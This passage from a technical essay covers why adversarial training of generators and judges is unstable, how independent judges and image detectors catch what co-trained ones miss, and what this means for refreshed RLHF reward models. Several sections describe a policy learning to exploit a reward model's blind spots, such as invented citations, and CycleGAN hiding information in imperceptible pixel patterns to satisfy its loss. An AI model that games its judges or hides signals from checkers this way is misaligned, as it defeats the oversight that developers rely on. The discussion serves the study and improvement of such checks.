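The musicians never played with the otherwise identical policy that lacked a discriminator. ReaLchords had also trained on fewer songs and without a bonus for varied choices, so the musicians' ratings can't isolate the discriminator's effect. In the simulations, ReaLchords and the policy without a discriminator had nearly the same variety on the main test (21.0 and 20.8), which suggests that those other differences mattered little.

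## Cycling, forgetting and unequal strength in joint training

Training a judge and a learner together can fail even when every label is correct and the loss has the right solution, because the two may never reach that solution. They may circle it, the judge may forget faults it used to penalise, or the judge may become so accurate that the learner gets nothing useful from it. Wu and colleagues, for example, had to hold their discriminator back so that the policy could catch up.

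### Two parameters going in circles

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, studied cycling in about the smallest GAN possible, which they call the Dirac-GAN. Every real data point is 0. The generator has one parameter, $\theta$, and always produces that number. The discriminator also has one parameter, $\psi$, and gives any number $x$ the score $\psi x$, so $\psi$ is the slope of the scores.

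With a linear loss, the discriminator tries to make the real score, which is always 0, exceed the generated score $\psi\theta$ by as much as possible. The generator tries to raise $\psi\theta$. If both take a step of size $\eta$ at the same moment, their new values are:

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\psi \qquad \psi' = \psi - \eta\theta$$

Both parameters stay fixed only at $\theta = \psi = 0$, where the generator matches the data and the discriminator is flat. Suppose $\theta$ starts at 1 and $\psi$ at 0. The discriminator tilts so that lower numbers score higher, and the generator moves down towards 0. The slope keeps getting steeper until the generator reaches 0, so the generator overshoots. The discriminator then tilts back, and the same thing happens on the other side.

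Squaring both new values and adding them makes the cross terms cancel:

$$\theta'^2 + \psi'^2 = (1+\eta^2)(\theta^2 + \psi^2)$$

Training spirals outward at $\eta = 0.1$, where the squared distance from the solution grows by 1% per step. After 100 steps, the squared distance is 2.70 times as large and the distance itself is 1.64 times as large. Smaller steps slow this growth but don't stop it. At $\eta = 0.01$, the same growth takes almost 10,000 steps.

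GANs usually update the two networks in turn. Mescheder and colleagues prove that, for moderate step sizes, these alternating updates don't spiral away from the solution, but don't approach it at a steady rate either. In their simulations, the parameters circled in stable loops. Giving the discriminator several updates per generator update doesn't help, and neither does switching to the original GAN loss.

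### Turning the spiral inward

When the generator is exactly right, any slope gives the real and generated points the same score, so the discriminator has no reason to flatten out. A gradient penalty supplies one by charging the discriminator for steepness. In the Dirac-GAN, the penalty is $\frac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$, and the discriminator's update becomes:

$$\psi' = \psi - \eta(\theta + \gamma\psi)$$

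For very small steps, the squared distance from the solution now falls at a rate of $2\gamma\psi^2$. The penalty acts like friction on a pendulum, which would otherwise swing forever. Starting from $\theta = 1$ and $\psi = 0$ with $\eta = 0.1$, the distances are:

| Training | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous updates | 1.28 | 1.64 |
| Alternating updates, generator first | 0.99 | 1.02 |
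| Simultaneous updates, penalty with $\gamma = 1$ | 0.13 | 0.008 |

Too much friction, however, slows training. In this example, training settles fastest at about $\gamma = 2$. At $\gamma = 10$, the discriminator hardly tilts, and the generator approaches 0 about ten times more slowly.

For real networks, Mescheder and colleagues proposed penalising the squared gradient of the discriminator's score with respect to its input:

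$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2\right]$$

A second penalty, $R_2$, does the same on generated samples. They prove that training with either penalty converges if it starts close enough to the solution, but the proof doesn't cover how training gets that close. With $R_1$, they trained a GAN on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and another on faces at 1,024 by 1,024 resolution, while GANs without a penalty quickly collapsed on such problems.

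The Dirac-GAN is an extreme case because all its data sit at one point. Earlier work had proved that ordinary GANs converge near the solution when the data spread over the whole space. Photographs are somewhere in between. Most changes to a photograph's pixels make it implausible as a photograph, so the data probably form a thin surface in the space of all images. The discriminator's output can slope steeply away from that surface without increasing its own loss, which is why Mescheder and colleagues consider their example typical.

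### When the discriminator is too good

In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) had already traced a different failure to the same low dimensionality. If a generator turns 100 random numbers into an image with 12,288 pixel values, its images form a surface of at most 100 dimensions in a 12,288-dimensional space. Two surfaces with so few dimensions almost never coincide over any stretch, just as two curves drawn on paper usually cross only at isolated points. A discriminator can therefore separate real images from generated ones perfectly, even if the generated ones look very good.

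A perfect discriminator scores 1 across the real images and 0 across the generated ones, and is flat almost everywhere on both. The generator learns from the discriminator's slope, and here there isn't any. If a discriminator differs from the perfect one by less than $\epsilon$, counting errors in both score and slope, the gradient that reaches the generator under the original loss is smaller than

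$$M\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}$$

where $M$ measures how strongly the images respond to the generator's parameters. At $\epsilon = 0.01$ the limit is about 1% of $M$.

Arjovsky and Bottou trained a GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, then froze the generator and trained a discriminator from scratch against it. The discriminator's accuracy reached 100%, sometimes within 50 updates, even against the generator that had trained longest and made remarkably good images. In one case the generator's gradient shrank by five orders of magnitude over 4,000 discriminator updates. The proof by Goodfellow and colleagues assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum before every generator step, but the closer a real discriminator gets to that optimum, the less the generator can learn from it.

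The non-saturating loss avoids the vanishing gradient but can make the generator's updates unstable. Its gradient depends on the discriminator's slope divided by its score. Both are almost zero when the discriminator is nearly perfect, so small errors in either can change the ratio drastically. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that the updates have infinite variance if these errors are independent random noise, though they concede that independence is too strong an assumption. In their experiments, the gradients still became larger and noisier as the discriminator improved, and following them made the images worse.

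### What the Wasserstein loss changes

Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, replaced the distance that the discriminator measures. They explain why with an example in which the real data lie on a vertical line at position 0 and the generated data lie on a parallel line at position $\theta$. Unless $\theta$ is 0, the lines don't overlap, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is $\log 2$ however far apart they are. The divergence therefore gives no information about which way to move the generated line.

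The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. For the two lines it is $|\theta|$, which falls steadily as they approach each other. It can also be written as a contest between scoring functions:

$$W = \max_{\|f\|_L \le 1}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_g}[f(x)]$$

The condition under the maximum means that $f$ can never be steeper than 1. A network called the critic learns $f$; it replaces the discriminator and can output any number. If $\theta$ is positive, the best critic for the two lines gives each point a score of minus its horizontal position, so real points score 0 and generated points score $-\theta$. The critic's slope is the same everywhere, so the generator gets the same gradient however far apart the lines are. Training the critic further makes its gradient more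 reliable, whereas it would make an ordinary discriminator's gradient vanish.

Arjovsky and colleagues gave the critic five updates for every generator update. They limited the critic's slope by clipping each of its weights to between −0.01 and 0.01, which they call "a clearly terrible way" to do it. Tight clipping can make gradients vanish in deep networks, and loose clipping slows the critic's training. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) replaced clipping with a penalty that pulls the critic's slope towards 1.

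Neither version cures cycling. Mescheder and colleagues show that both fail to converge on the Dirac-GAN when the critic gets a fixed number of updates per round. As the generator passes 0, the best critic's slope jumps from one extreme to the other, and a few small updates can't change the trained critic that much. A penalty that pulls the slope toward 1 also keeps moving the generator after it has reached the right answer. $R_1$ pulls the slope toward 0 instead, so the generator can stay there.

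A language-model policy learns only from its judge's scores for whole answers, not from the judge's gradient. Vanishing gradients of this exact kind therefore can't affect it, but rescaling the scores can cause a related problem. GRPO, the algorithm that Ye and colleagues used to train their students, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 3 and 1 then produce practically the same update as scores of 2.001 and 1.999. If a judge can no longer distinguish between a policy's answers, random errors in its scores can produce updates as large as those from real differences in quality.

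### How a judge forgets

A discriminator that trains only on current samples gets no further examples of a fault once the generator stops producing it. Later updates aimed at other faults can raise or lower its score for samples with the old one. If that score rises far enough, producing the old fault can lower the generator's loss again.

Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues at Apple encountered this problem in *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training* (2016). They wanted to train a network to tell which way a person is looking. Computer-generated pictures of eyes come with the gaze direction already known but look artificial, so they trained a second network, the refiner, to make the pictures look real. A discriminator judged the results, and a penalty discouraged the refiner from changing the pictures too much. The refiner kept reintroducing artefacts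 that the discriminator had forgotten.

Their remedy was to keep a buffer of earlier refined images. Each discriminator update works as follows:

1. Take half of the batch's refined images from the current refiner and half at random from the buffer.
2. Train the discriminator to tell all of them from real photographs.
3. Replace a few randomly chosen images in the buffer, half a batch's worth, with new ones.

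An old image is still a fake, so its label stays correct. Because images are replaced at random, some stay in the buffer much longer than average.

The researchers measured the effect by training gaze estimators on the refined pictures and testing them on real photographs. The average error was 7.8 degrees with the buffer and 12.2 degrees without it. An estimator trained on the unrefined pictures had an error of 11.2 degrees, so refining them against a judge trained without the buffer was worse than not refining them at all. Without the buffer, obvious artefacts appeared around the corners of the eyes.

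### Past answers in a discriminator's batch

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, by Haixu Ma and colleagues at Meta AI, applies the same idea to GAD, in which a student language model trains against a discriminator that compares its answers with a teacher's. They filled half of each discriminator batch with comparisons drawn from a pool of the 4,096 most recent past ones. These replaced new comparisons, so the discriminator trained on no more comparisons than in ordinary GAD. The student still trained only on its own fresh answers.

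Averaged over four sets of prompts, the students' scores rose by the following number of points over ordinary GAD:

| Model that scored the answers | Qwen2.5-7B student | Llama-3.1-8B student |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The gains are small, but the pool scored higher in all 24 combinations of student, scoring model and prompt set. These combinations share prompts and answers, so they aren't independent tests. For the Qwen student under the last two scoring models, the pool added about as much as GAD had added over plain imitation, or more, except for a smaller margin under Qwen2.5-72B.

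In one run, Ma and colleagues also tracked how often the discriminator picked out the teacher's answer just before each of 748 updates. With ordinary GAD, its accuracy fell below 50% six times, meaning it preferred the student's answer more often than the teacher's. With the pool, this happened once. The lowest accuracy rose from 41% to 46%, and the fluctuations were about a fifth smaller. Each discriminator faced its own student, so the steadier accuracy could partly reflect a steadier student.

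The pool held only about 16 steps' worth of comparisons, too few to include examples of an exploit that the student had stopped using hundreds of steps earlier. The benefit more likely came from damping short-term swings.

The pool also biases the reward, because it mixes in how often earlier students gave each answer. If a teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and a student gives answer B 80% of the time, the ideal reward gap is 2.77 points in favour of A. The gap shrinks to 2.01 if earlier students split evenly between the two answers and supply half of the batch.

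The bias can also push a student away from a teacher it already matches. If teacher and student both split evenly between A and B, but the pool's students gave A only 20% of the time, A still scores 0.62 points higher. The student would keep moving towards A until the pool caught up. Ma and colleagues prove that a pool makes the reward more accurate overall when it removes more variance than it adds in squared bias. They assume this condition holds in their training, and the higher scores are only indirect evidence for it.

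### Whether instability is inherent

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* that GANs don't deserve their reputation for being hard to train. Their model, R3GAN, uses a loss that Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced in *The relativistic discriminator* (2018). A relativistic discriminator scores a generated image relative to a real one instead of judging each image alone. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, and R3GAN's version is the Bradley–Terry loss used to train reward models.

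The pairing is meant to prevent mode collapse. An ordinary discriminator may need only one boundary between real and generated images, and the generator can satisfy it by moving all its images just across that boundary, in the same place. Comparing generated images with many different real ones removes this easy way out. But Huang and colleagues prove that the relativistic loss alone doesn't always converge, so they added both gradient penalties. They tested the combinations on the dataset of three-digit images with 1,000 possible combinations:

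| Loss | Penalty | Combinations produced |
|---|---|---|
| Relativistic | $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 1,000 |
| Ordinary | $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 693 |
| Relativistic | $R_1$ only | Training diverged |
| Ordinary | $R_1$ only | Training diverged |

The penalties stabilised training, and the loss made the generated images varied. In theory, $R_1$ is enough for stability near the solution. Early in training, far from the solution, a penalty on real images does little to control the discriminator's behaviour on generated images, and its gradient on those images exploded.

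Huang and colleagues then removed the many special tricks from StyleGAN2, a leading face generator, which worsened its Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) from 7.52 to 12.46. The new loss lowered this only to 11.65, and modernising the networks lowered it to 7.05. Most of the improvement therefore came from better networks, which the researchers say the stable loss allowed them to use. With full training, R3GAN reached 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2. The stripped-down StyleGAN2 had also trained stably with $R_1$ alone, so the need for a second penalty depends on the task and the networks.

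The choice of loss is not enough by itself to make training stable. Jolicoeur-Martineau found relativistic GANs significantly more stable than ordinary ones, but *Bridging GANs and Bayesian Neural Networks via Partial Stochasticity* (2025) found them generally less stable than Wasserstein GANs. On handwritten digits, the relativistic GANs' Fréchet distance averaged 102 with a standard deviation of 184, so some runs must have gone very badly.

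Huang and colleagues did not test R3GAN on large text-to-image tasks or high-resolution ImageNet. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) later reported instability that depends on model size. Adjusting the learning rate to the network's width and adding supervision to its early layers together made training reliable across the sizes tested.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Flow Models*, found that training simply diverged when they switched to a standard transformer. They blame a freedom in the GAN objective, which specifies the collection of images but not which noise should produce which image. With two noise inputs and two images, either pairing is perfect, and with realistic numbers of inputs the generator can drift endlessly among equally good solutions. Lin and colleagues added a cost for the distance between each noise input and its image:

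$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ot}} = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\tfrac{1}{n}\|G(z) - z\|^2\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of values in the image. In theory, this term singles out the solution that moves the noise as little as possible. If the term is too weak, training can get stuck, and if it is too strong, the generator just copies the noise, so its weight was reduced over time. A standard transformer then trained successfully and produced ImageNet pictures in a single step with a Fréchet distance of 2.38. According to *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026), these models still rely on gradient penalties, altered discriminator inputs and discriminator resets.

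Instability can therefore be avoided in many settings, but the adversarial game doesn't remove it on its own. The successful methods add something to the game, such as friction, memory or an anchor. The convergence proofs for gradient penalties still apply only near the solution.

### A judge with one fixed view

Long training can also fail more gradually. In *ROAD*, Li, You and Huang (2026) trained a one-step text-to-image generator against a discriminator built on a frozen vision model. The vision model turns each image into features, a fixed random transformation mixes them, and the trainable part of the discriminator scores the result. Image quality improved quickly, then began to oscillate and slowly decline. Standard remedies for an overfitted discriminator hardly helped.

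Li and colleagues attribute the decline to the fixed mixing. Any such mixing registers some features strongly and others faintly, and the generator corrects only the differences that register strongly. In one test, they replaced the mixing with a new random one without retraining the discriminator. The average gap between its scores for real and generated images fell from about 5.0 to about 0. This is weak evidence, since scrambling the inputs of any trained network would probably ruin its scores.

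In their other, more telling test, they trained simple new classifiers to separate real from generated images, some using the old mixing and some a new one. The classifiers did worse with the old mixing. The generator had evidently removed more of the differences visible through its own judge's mixing than of those visible through a new one. Redrawing the mixing every 5,000 steps, while keeping everything else the networks had learned, prevented the late decline.

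### What can recur between rounds of RLHF

Smooth cycling like the Dirac-GAN's requires two models that update in response to each other every few steps. GAD's discriminator updates this often, but a reward model that developers refresh after thousands of policy steps does not. The reward model's target is also steadier, because its ideal scores don't depend on what the policy currently produces, so accurate labels wouldn't train it to push the policy past the best answer.

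A policy can still overshoot, because each new reward model is accurate only near the answers it was trained on. Suppose an answer's true quality is $-\theta^2$, which is highest at $\theta = 0$. The reward model has learned the correct slope at the current policy, $-2\theta$, but wrongly assumes that the slope is the same everywhere. If the policy moves $\kappa$ times that slope before the next refresh, it lands at $(1-2\kappa)\theta$. At $\kappa = 0.25$, its distance from the best answer halves every round. At $\kappa = 1$, the policy alternates between $\theta$ and $-\theta$ forever, and above that each jump is larger than the last. This happens because the policy is optimised too far between refreshes, even though each refresh gives the correct slope at the current policy. A stronger KL penalty or earlier stopping would make $\kappa$ smaller.

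Forgetting can also happen when updates are infrequent. A reward model trained only on the newest comparisons may get no examples of an exploit that the policy dropped two rounds ago. Training this way did little harm in the four rounds that Wolf and colleagues simulated, but it might do more harm over more rounds.

Keeping old data is also safer for a reward model than for a discriminator. The bias that Ma and colleagues accept arises because old answers don't reflect how often the current student gives each answer. A reward model learns from human judgments of which of two answers is better, and those stay true however much the policy changes. Old comparisons can take up capacity that a small reward model needs for recent answers, but they don't change the scores it should ideally give.

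A judge that becomes too good is a problem mostly when its training labels record where a sample came from. A discriminator can reach perfect accuracy by detecting some trace of how an image was made, however good the image is. When people compare two answers from the same policy, both have the same origin, so a reward model can become more accurate only by better predicting what people prefer. Developers reintroduce labels of origin when they automatically mark an attacker's answers as bad, as Bukharin and colleagues did.

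The fixed view that Li and colleagues describe could persist through any number of rounds. Wolf and colleagues started every new reward model from the same checkpoint, so all of them began with the same features. Training can change these features, unlike those of the frozen vision model in ROAD, but a few thousand comparisons may not change them much. If the checkpoint's features barely encode whether a cited source exists, for example, each new reward model could miss invented citations, and each new policy could learn to exploit the same failure.

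## What an independent judge finds that a co-trained one misses

If every new reward model fails to detect invented citations, the policy's scores can rise from round to round while its answers get worse. GANs have a similar problem because a discriminator only has to keep up with its own generator, so the pair's scores can stay level whether or not the images improve. Researchers have therefore tested generators with judges that were not used to train them.

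### What the scores within a pair leave open

The Elo system for rating chess players, which uses the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, shows why outside judges are needed. If a generator and its discriminator start with equal Elo ratings and both gain 400 points, the generator still wins half of their contests, though it would win 91% against the earlier discriminator. It would also win half if neither network had gained anything, so you can't tell from their record against each other whether they have improved.

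The GAN's value function is ambiguous in the same way. It measures the distance between real and generated images only when the discriminator is optimal, and any weaker discriminator gives a lower value. A discriminator that scores every image ½ gives $-\log 4$ no matter how bad the images are, and this is also the value for a perfect generator.

A separately trained judge provides a second measurement:

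1. Take a snapshot of the generator and draw new samples from it.
2. Collect real images that neither the generator nor its discriminator has trained on.
3. Train a new judge to tell some of these real images from some of the samples.
4. Measure its accuracy on the rest.

If a judge has accuracy $a$ on equal numbers of real and generated images, then, apart from sampling error, the probability of some set of images differs by at least $2a-1$ between the two distributions. At 99% accuracy, that difference is at least 0.98. An accuracy of 50% doesn't show that the generator matches the real distribution, because another judge might still tell the two apart.

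### Tournaments between stages of training

In *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) trained a GAN on photographs of house numbers. They saved 20 versions each of the generator and the discriminator (the judge) at different stages of training, and matched every generator against every discriminator. In each match, the discriminator judged a batch of generated images and a batch of real ones, and every mistake counted as a win for the generator. The real images kept a discriminator from winning by calling everything fake.

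The generators' average win rates tracked their progress about as well as a standard measure based on a house-number classifier. When Olsson and colleagues removed the matches between versions from distant stages of training, win rates were no longer informative. A rating system similar to Elo still ranked the generators sensibly, because it accounted for each opponent's strength.

The newest discriminator was not always the best judge. On a toy problem, the generator had learned its target almost perfectly by iteration 8,000, and discriminators from then on did not give useful judgments, even of earlier and worse generators. Discriminators that trained against ten past generators still did.

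The tournaments had weaknesses too. Each discriminator judged one image at a time, so a generator with little variety could do well. The discriminators could also misjudge images unlike any in their training. When Olsson and colleagues covered much or even all of a real photograph with black rectangles, its rating fell only slightly more than the rating of a photograph they had just lightened.

Networks from the same training run may also share weaknesses that an outside opponent could exploit. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay about inputs designed to fool neural networks, noted that KataGo, a Go program trained mainly by playing itself, is still vulnerable to such attacks.

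### A critic that never trains the generator

Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used held-out data to look for a different fault, overfitting, in *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs* (2017). They trained generators on celebrity photographs, some as Wasserstein GANs and some by maximum likelihood, which makes the training images as probable as possible. They also trained an independent critic alongside each generator, using a separate validation set. The generator never received this critic's gradients.

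With $\hat f$ for the independent critic's score, the estimated distance between a set of images $x$ and the generated images $g$ is:

$$\hat W(x,g) = \text{average of } \hat f(x) - \text{average of } \hat f(g)$$

Danihelka and colleagues calculated this distance for the generator's training images and for a test set that no network had trained on. The term for the generated images is the same both times, so any difference comes from how the critic scores the two sets of real images. It scored the training images closer to the generated ones, which showed that the generators were overfitting. The generators could also get gradually worse on the validation set during training, and they warn that looking at samples can then be misleading.

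The independent critic correctly ranked the deepest network best among the generators trained by maximum likelihood, but it scored the shallowest and deepest GAN generators about equally. Both GAN generators had trained against the same type of critic, which apparently limited what the deeper one could learn.

These generators had an unusual design that let the researchers calculate the exact probability density of any image. The GAN-trained generators produced faces that looked more coherent than those from generators trained by maximum likelihood, but they gave real validation images a lower density than a model that treats all images as equally likely. They had concentrated almost all their probability on a very thin part of the space of images. Danihelka and colleagues suggest that a critic might have to be more powerful to detect the excessive correlations between pixels this involves.

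### One classifier and many generators

The best-known independent judge of GAN images is the classifier in Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*. They trained it on 720,000 images, half of them real and half from ProGAN, a leading GAN of the time. They tested it on ten other generators using average precision, which measures how well the classifier's scores rank generated images above real ones. A random ranking scores about 50% and a perfect one scores 100%.

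The classifier reached 99.6% on StyleGAN, 98.2% on StarGAN and 84.5% on BigGAN. StyleGAN2 came out after the main experiments, and the classifier reached 99.1% on it without retraining. StyleGAN2's discriminator had trained against its generator throughout, yet the images still had traces that a classifier trained on a different GAN could recognise. According to *Discovering Transferable Forensic Features for CNN-generated Images Detection* (2022), colour was critical to this transfer.

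Five of the ten generators had trained without a discriminator. The classifier still reached 97% to 99% on three of them, 89% on a face-swapping program and 70.5% on a network that sharpens low-resolution photographs. Some of the traces therefore probably come from how such networks build images, by repeatedly enlarging a small grid, and adversarial training did not remove them.

Newer generators have largely overcome that classifier. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, tested it and other detectors on images from 26 generators released in 2025 and 2026. They then retrained the detectors on 12,660 images from the new collection, half of them real, and tested them again there and on two outside collections. The table gives accuracy, for which chance is 50%:

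| Detector | As released | Retrained | Retrained, on DailyBench | Retrained, on Treasure-37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' classifier | 52.8% | 84.8% | 66.1% | 68.0% |
| AIDE (2025) | 49.7% | 87.1% | 52.3% | 64.1% |
| Ding and colleagues' MAFDNet | – | 88.5% | 69.8% | 68.3% |

The 2019 classifier, as released, caught only 9.4% of the generated images. Retraining the same design raised that to 86.6%, so recent images still have detectable traces, but different ones. The drop on the outside collections shows that even up-to-date detectors depend heavily on which images they trained on. An independent judge therefore goes out of date even if no generator trains against it.

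Images that circulate online are harder still. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 AI-generated or edited images, many of which had accompanied false claims about events, and 638 genuine photographs. Ten specialised visual detectors averaged 58% accuracy, with the two classes weighted equally. Eight general-purpose AI models averaged 73%, and the best of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, reached 79% but missed 40% of the fakes.

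### Why discriminators let traces through

Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021), in *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, studied a trace in the high frequencies of an image, meaning variation from one pixel to the next. They fitted a simple curve to each image's high-frequency content and trained a small classifier on the results. The classifier identified StyleGAN2 faces with 99% accuracy from the trace that training against a large discriminator had left in place.

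*SSD-GAN* (2020) suggests that discriminators lose fine detail because they repeatedly shrink an image as they process it, so training does little to correct that detail in the generator's output. Schwarz and colleagues tested this by removing the generator and letting the discriminator's gradient adjust an image's pixels directly, so the generator's design couldn't cause any errors. When the target images had equally strong coarse and fine patterns, the pixels matched both at about the same speed. The discriminators did poorly on weak patterns at any scale, and the finest detail in photographs is usually weak. The shrinking steps did add artefacts.

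*Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) reports almost the opposite, that discriminators rely on high frequencies as a shortcut. Both findings could be right if discriminators overreact to strong differences in fine detail and overlook weak ones.

Schwarz and colleagues also tried to close the gap by adding a second discriminator that looked only at the frequencies. They continued training StyleGAN2 with it and measured both the small classifier's accuracy and the Fréchet distance (lower is better):

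| Images | Detection before | Detection after | Fréchet distance before | Fréchet distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 92% | 80% | 6.5 | 8.4 |
| Dogs | 92% | 66% | 7.4 | 12.1 |
| Faces | 99% | 94% | 2.8 | 3.1 |

The images became harder to detect in every case, but their Fréchet distance got worse.

### Harmless traces and evaded judges

A trace that a discriminator misses can be harmless if the images are judged by how they look to people. Wang and colleagues ranked generated images by how fake their classifier found them, and for most generators the ranking had little to do with visual quality. Removing such a trace may not improve the images for a viewer, and the dog pictures suggest that it can make them worse. *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios* (Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring, 2020) already described the best generated faces as hard for people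 to tell from real ones.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found a missed signal that did have a function. CycleGAN learns to translate between two kinds of image, in this case aerial photographs and street maps. One network, $F$, turns a photograph $x$ into a map, and another, $G$, turns maps into photographs. Discriminators judge whether the results look real, and a further loss penalises any difference between the original photograph and its reconstruction:

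$$\|G(F(x)) - x\|$$

This loss is meant to make the map represent what is in the photograph. An ordinary map doesn't record the colour of a roof or the position of every tree, so it can't contain enough information for an exact reconstruction. Yet the reconstructions were nearly perfect. In one example, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared in the reconstruction, although the map showed that area as solid grey.

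The first network had hidden the missing details in the map as faint variations between neighbouring pixels. Chu and colleagues confirmed this by damaging the maps. Random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, changed the reconstruction almost as much as far stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly across neighbouring pixels had little effect.

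The second network, $G$, had also adapted to the hidden signal. Chu and colleagues found that they could imperceptibly alter almost any map to make $G$ produce a photograph of their choice, and the alteration needed shrank as training went on. Both networks were trained to lower the same loss, so training did not push either one to expose the other's shortcut. The map discriminator could have penalised the signal, but the signal evidently remained at the end of training.

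The map is fine as a picture, since a person looking at it would see nothing wrong. But the low reconstruction loss is no evidence that the translation preserves meaning, because the information travels through a channel that was never meant to carry it. Whether a missed artefact matters therefore depends on what the score is supposed to guarantee.

Removing the artefact and checking whether the training score gets worse helps show its source. If the score gets worse, as CycleGAN's reconstruction loss does, training rewarded the artefact, and more training may strengthen it. If the score stays the same, the artefact is more likely a by-product of the network's design. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) uses this removal as a remedy for CycleGAN by filtering high frequencies out of the generated images. The filter also removes some genuine fine detail, which the researchers consider unnecessary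 for their task of outlining cell nuclei.

### What makes a judge stronger

Amodei and colleagues wanted the checker to be more powerful than the agent but did not define "powerful". Size is the most obvious measure, but the evidence for it is mixed. When Ding and colleagues varied the size of their detector, accuracy rose from 78.6% with 0.18 million parameters to 88.5% with 1.04 million, then fell to 84.7% with 5.78 million.

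In contrast, a team in a 2026 detection contest found that larger models consistently did better, and entered a pair with 7 billion parameters each (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026, *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*). The team started from pretrained vision models and used about a million training images, roughly 80 times as many as Ding and colleagues. Extra capacity seems to help only when there is enough data to use it. But Arora and colleagues' bound on discriminators shows that a judge can also be too small, however much data it is trained on.

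*Ironing Out the Squiggles* recounts a related disagreement from 2018. Paul Christiano guessed that a network needs more capacity, and hence more data, to correctly classify every slightly altered version of an image than to correctly classify most images. With enough of both, he thought, adversarial training would probably work. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected that more computing power alone would not remove errors on altered images. The essay cautiously favours Christiano's view, and the detection results are compatible with his guess.

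The variety of the data can matter more than the amount. When Wang and colleagues increased the kinds of scene in the training set from 2 to 16, average precision across all the generators rose from 81.3% to 91.4%. Using fewer images while keeping all 20 kinds lowered precision much less than using fewer kinds.

Longer training also improves a judge, as Arjovsky and Bottou found when they trained new discriminators against a frozen generator. An independent judge can be trained for as long as necessary, because no generator depends on its gradient.

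A critic can need fewer updates if it has more information about the generator's current output. Danihelka and colleagues gave a training critic 64 extra samples from the current generator each time it scored a batch, so its scores could reflect changes in the generator before its own parameters changed. When they cut critic updates from five per generator step to two, the generator learned to produce realistic images with this critic but not with an ordinary one.

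Information about where an image came from can help even more. Yu and colleagues showed general-purpose models some fakes both as full social-media posts and as cropped pictures. In 12 of the posts, cropping removed both the text of the claim and a sign of AI generation, such as a watermark. For those posts, the share of fakes that the models caught fell by 45 percentage points. Similarly, a judge of a chatbot's answer can check more if it can open the cited sources, run the code or see which tools the chatbot used.

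### Checking a refreshed reward model

For RLHF, a tournament like Olsson and colleagues' would compare policies from every round on new prompts. Scores from different rounds' reward models have no common zero point, so the comparison should use win rates against a fixed set of reference answers. Suppose the newest reward model prefers the newest policy's answer 80% of the time, while outside raters prefer it 52% of the time. With 400 comparisons, the raters' result has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so it doesn't show a clear improvement, despite the reward model's 80%.

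The raters should be people who didn't label the training data and don't know which policy wrote which answer. They can still make the same mistakes as the original labelers, as the misled evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment showed. Developers can measure this by including answers with known errors and counting how many the raters approve. They can also give the raters more time and better tools than the original labelers had.

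People and models may share some blind spots. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Guy Gaziv and colleagues made small changes to pictures to alter how adversarially trained classifiers labeled them. The changes also altered the judgments of people who saw the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size did not.

A judge from another model family avoids some of the weaknesses that reward models inherit from a shared starting checkpoint. But a different architecture may not be enough. According to the same essay, an input designed to fool one model often fools others, and those models may even give it the same wrong label. One explanation is that different models learn the same fragile but useful patterns from similar data. The second judge should therefore also be trained on different preference data.

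Tasks with checkable answers give the strongest evidence, provided the policy hasn't trained on them. Developers can also use these tasks to test the other judges, by measuring how often the raters and the second model approve answers known to be wrong. But as with Kimi K2's critic, such tasks may not reveal faults in other kinds of answers.

Shared blind spots limit what all these checks can add. Suppose each judge misses 30% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, few faults escape several judges. If 20% of faults are invisible to every judge, and each judge misses an eighth of the rest, adding judges soon stops helping:

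| Number of judges | Missed by all, independent mistakes | Missed by all, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21% |
| 3 | 3% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 20% |

The effect on a trained policy is worse than the table suggests, because training against the first judge favours the faults that judge misses. In the shared case, a second judge catches 70% of all faults but only 29% of those the first one missed.

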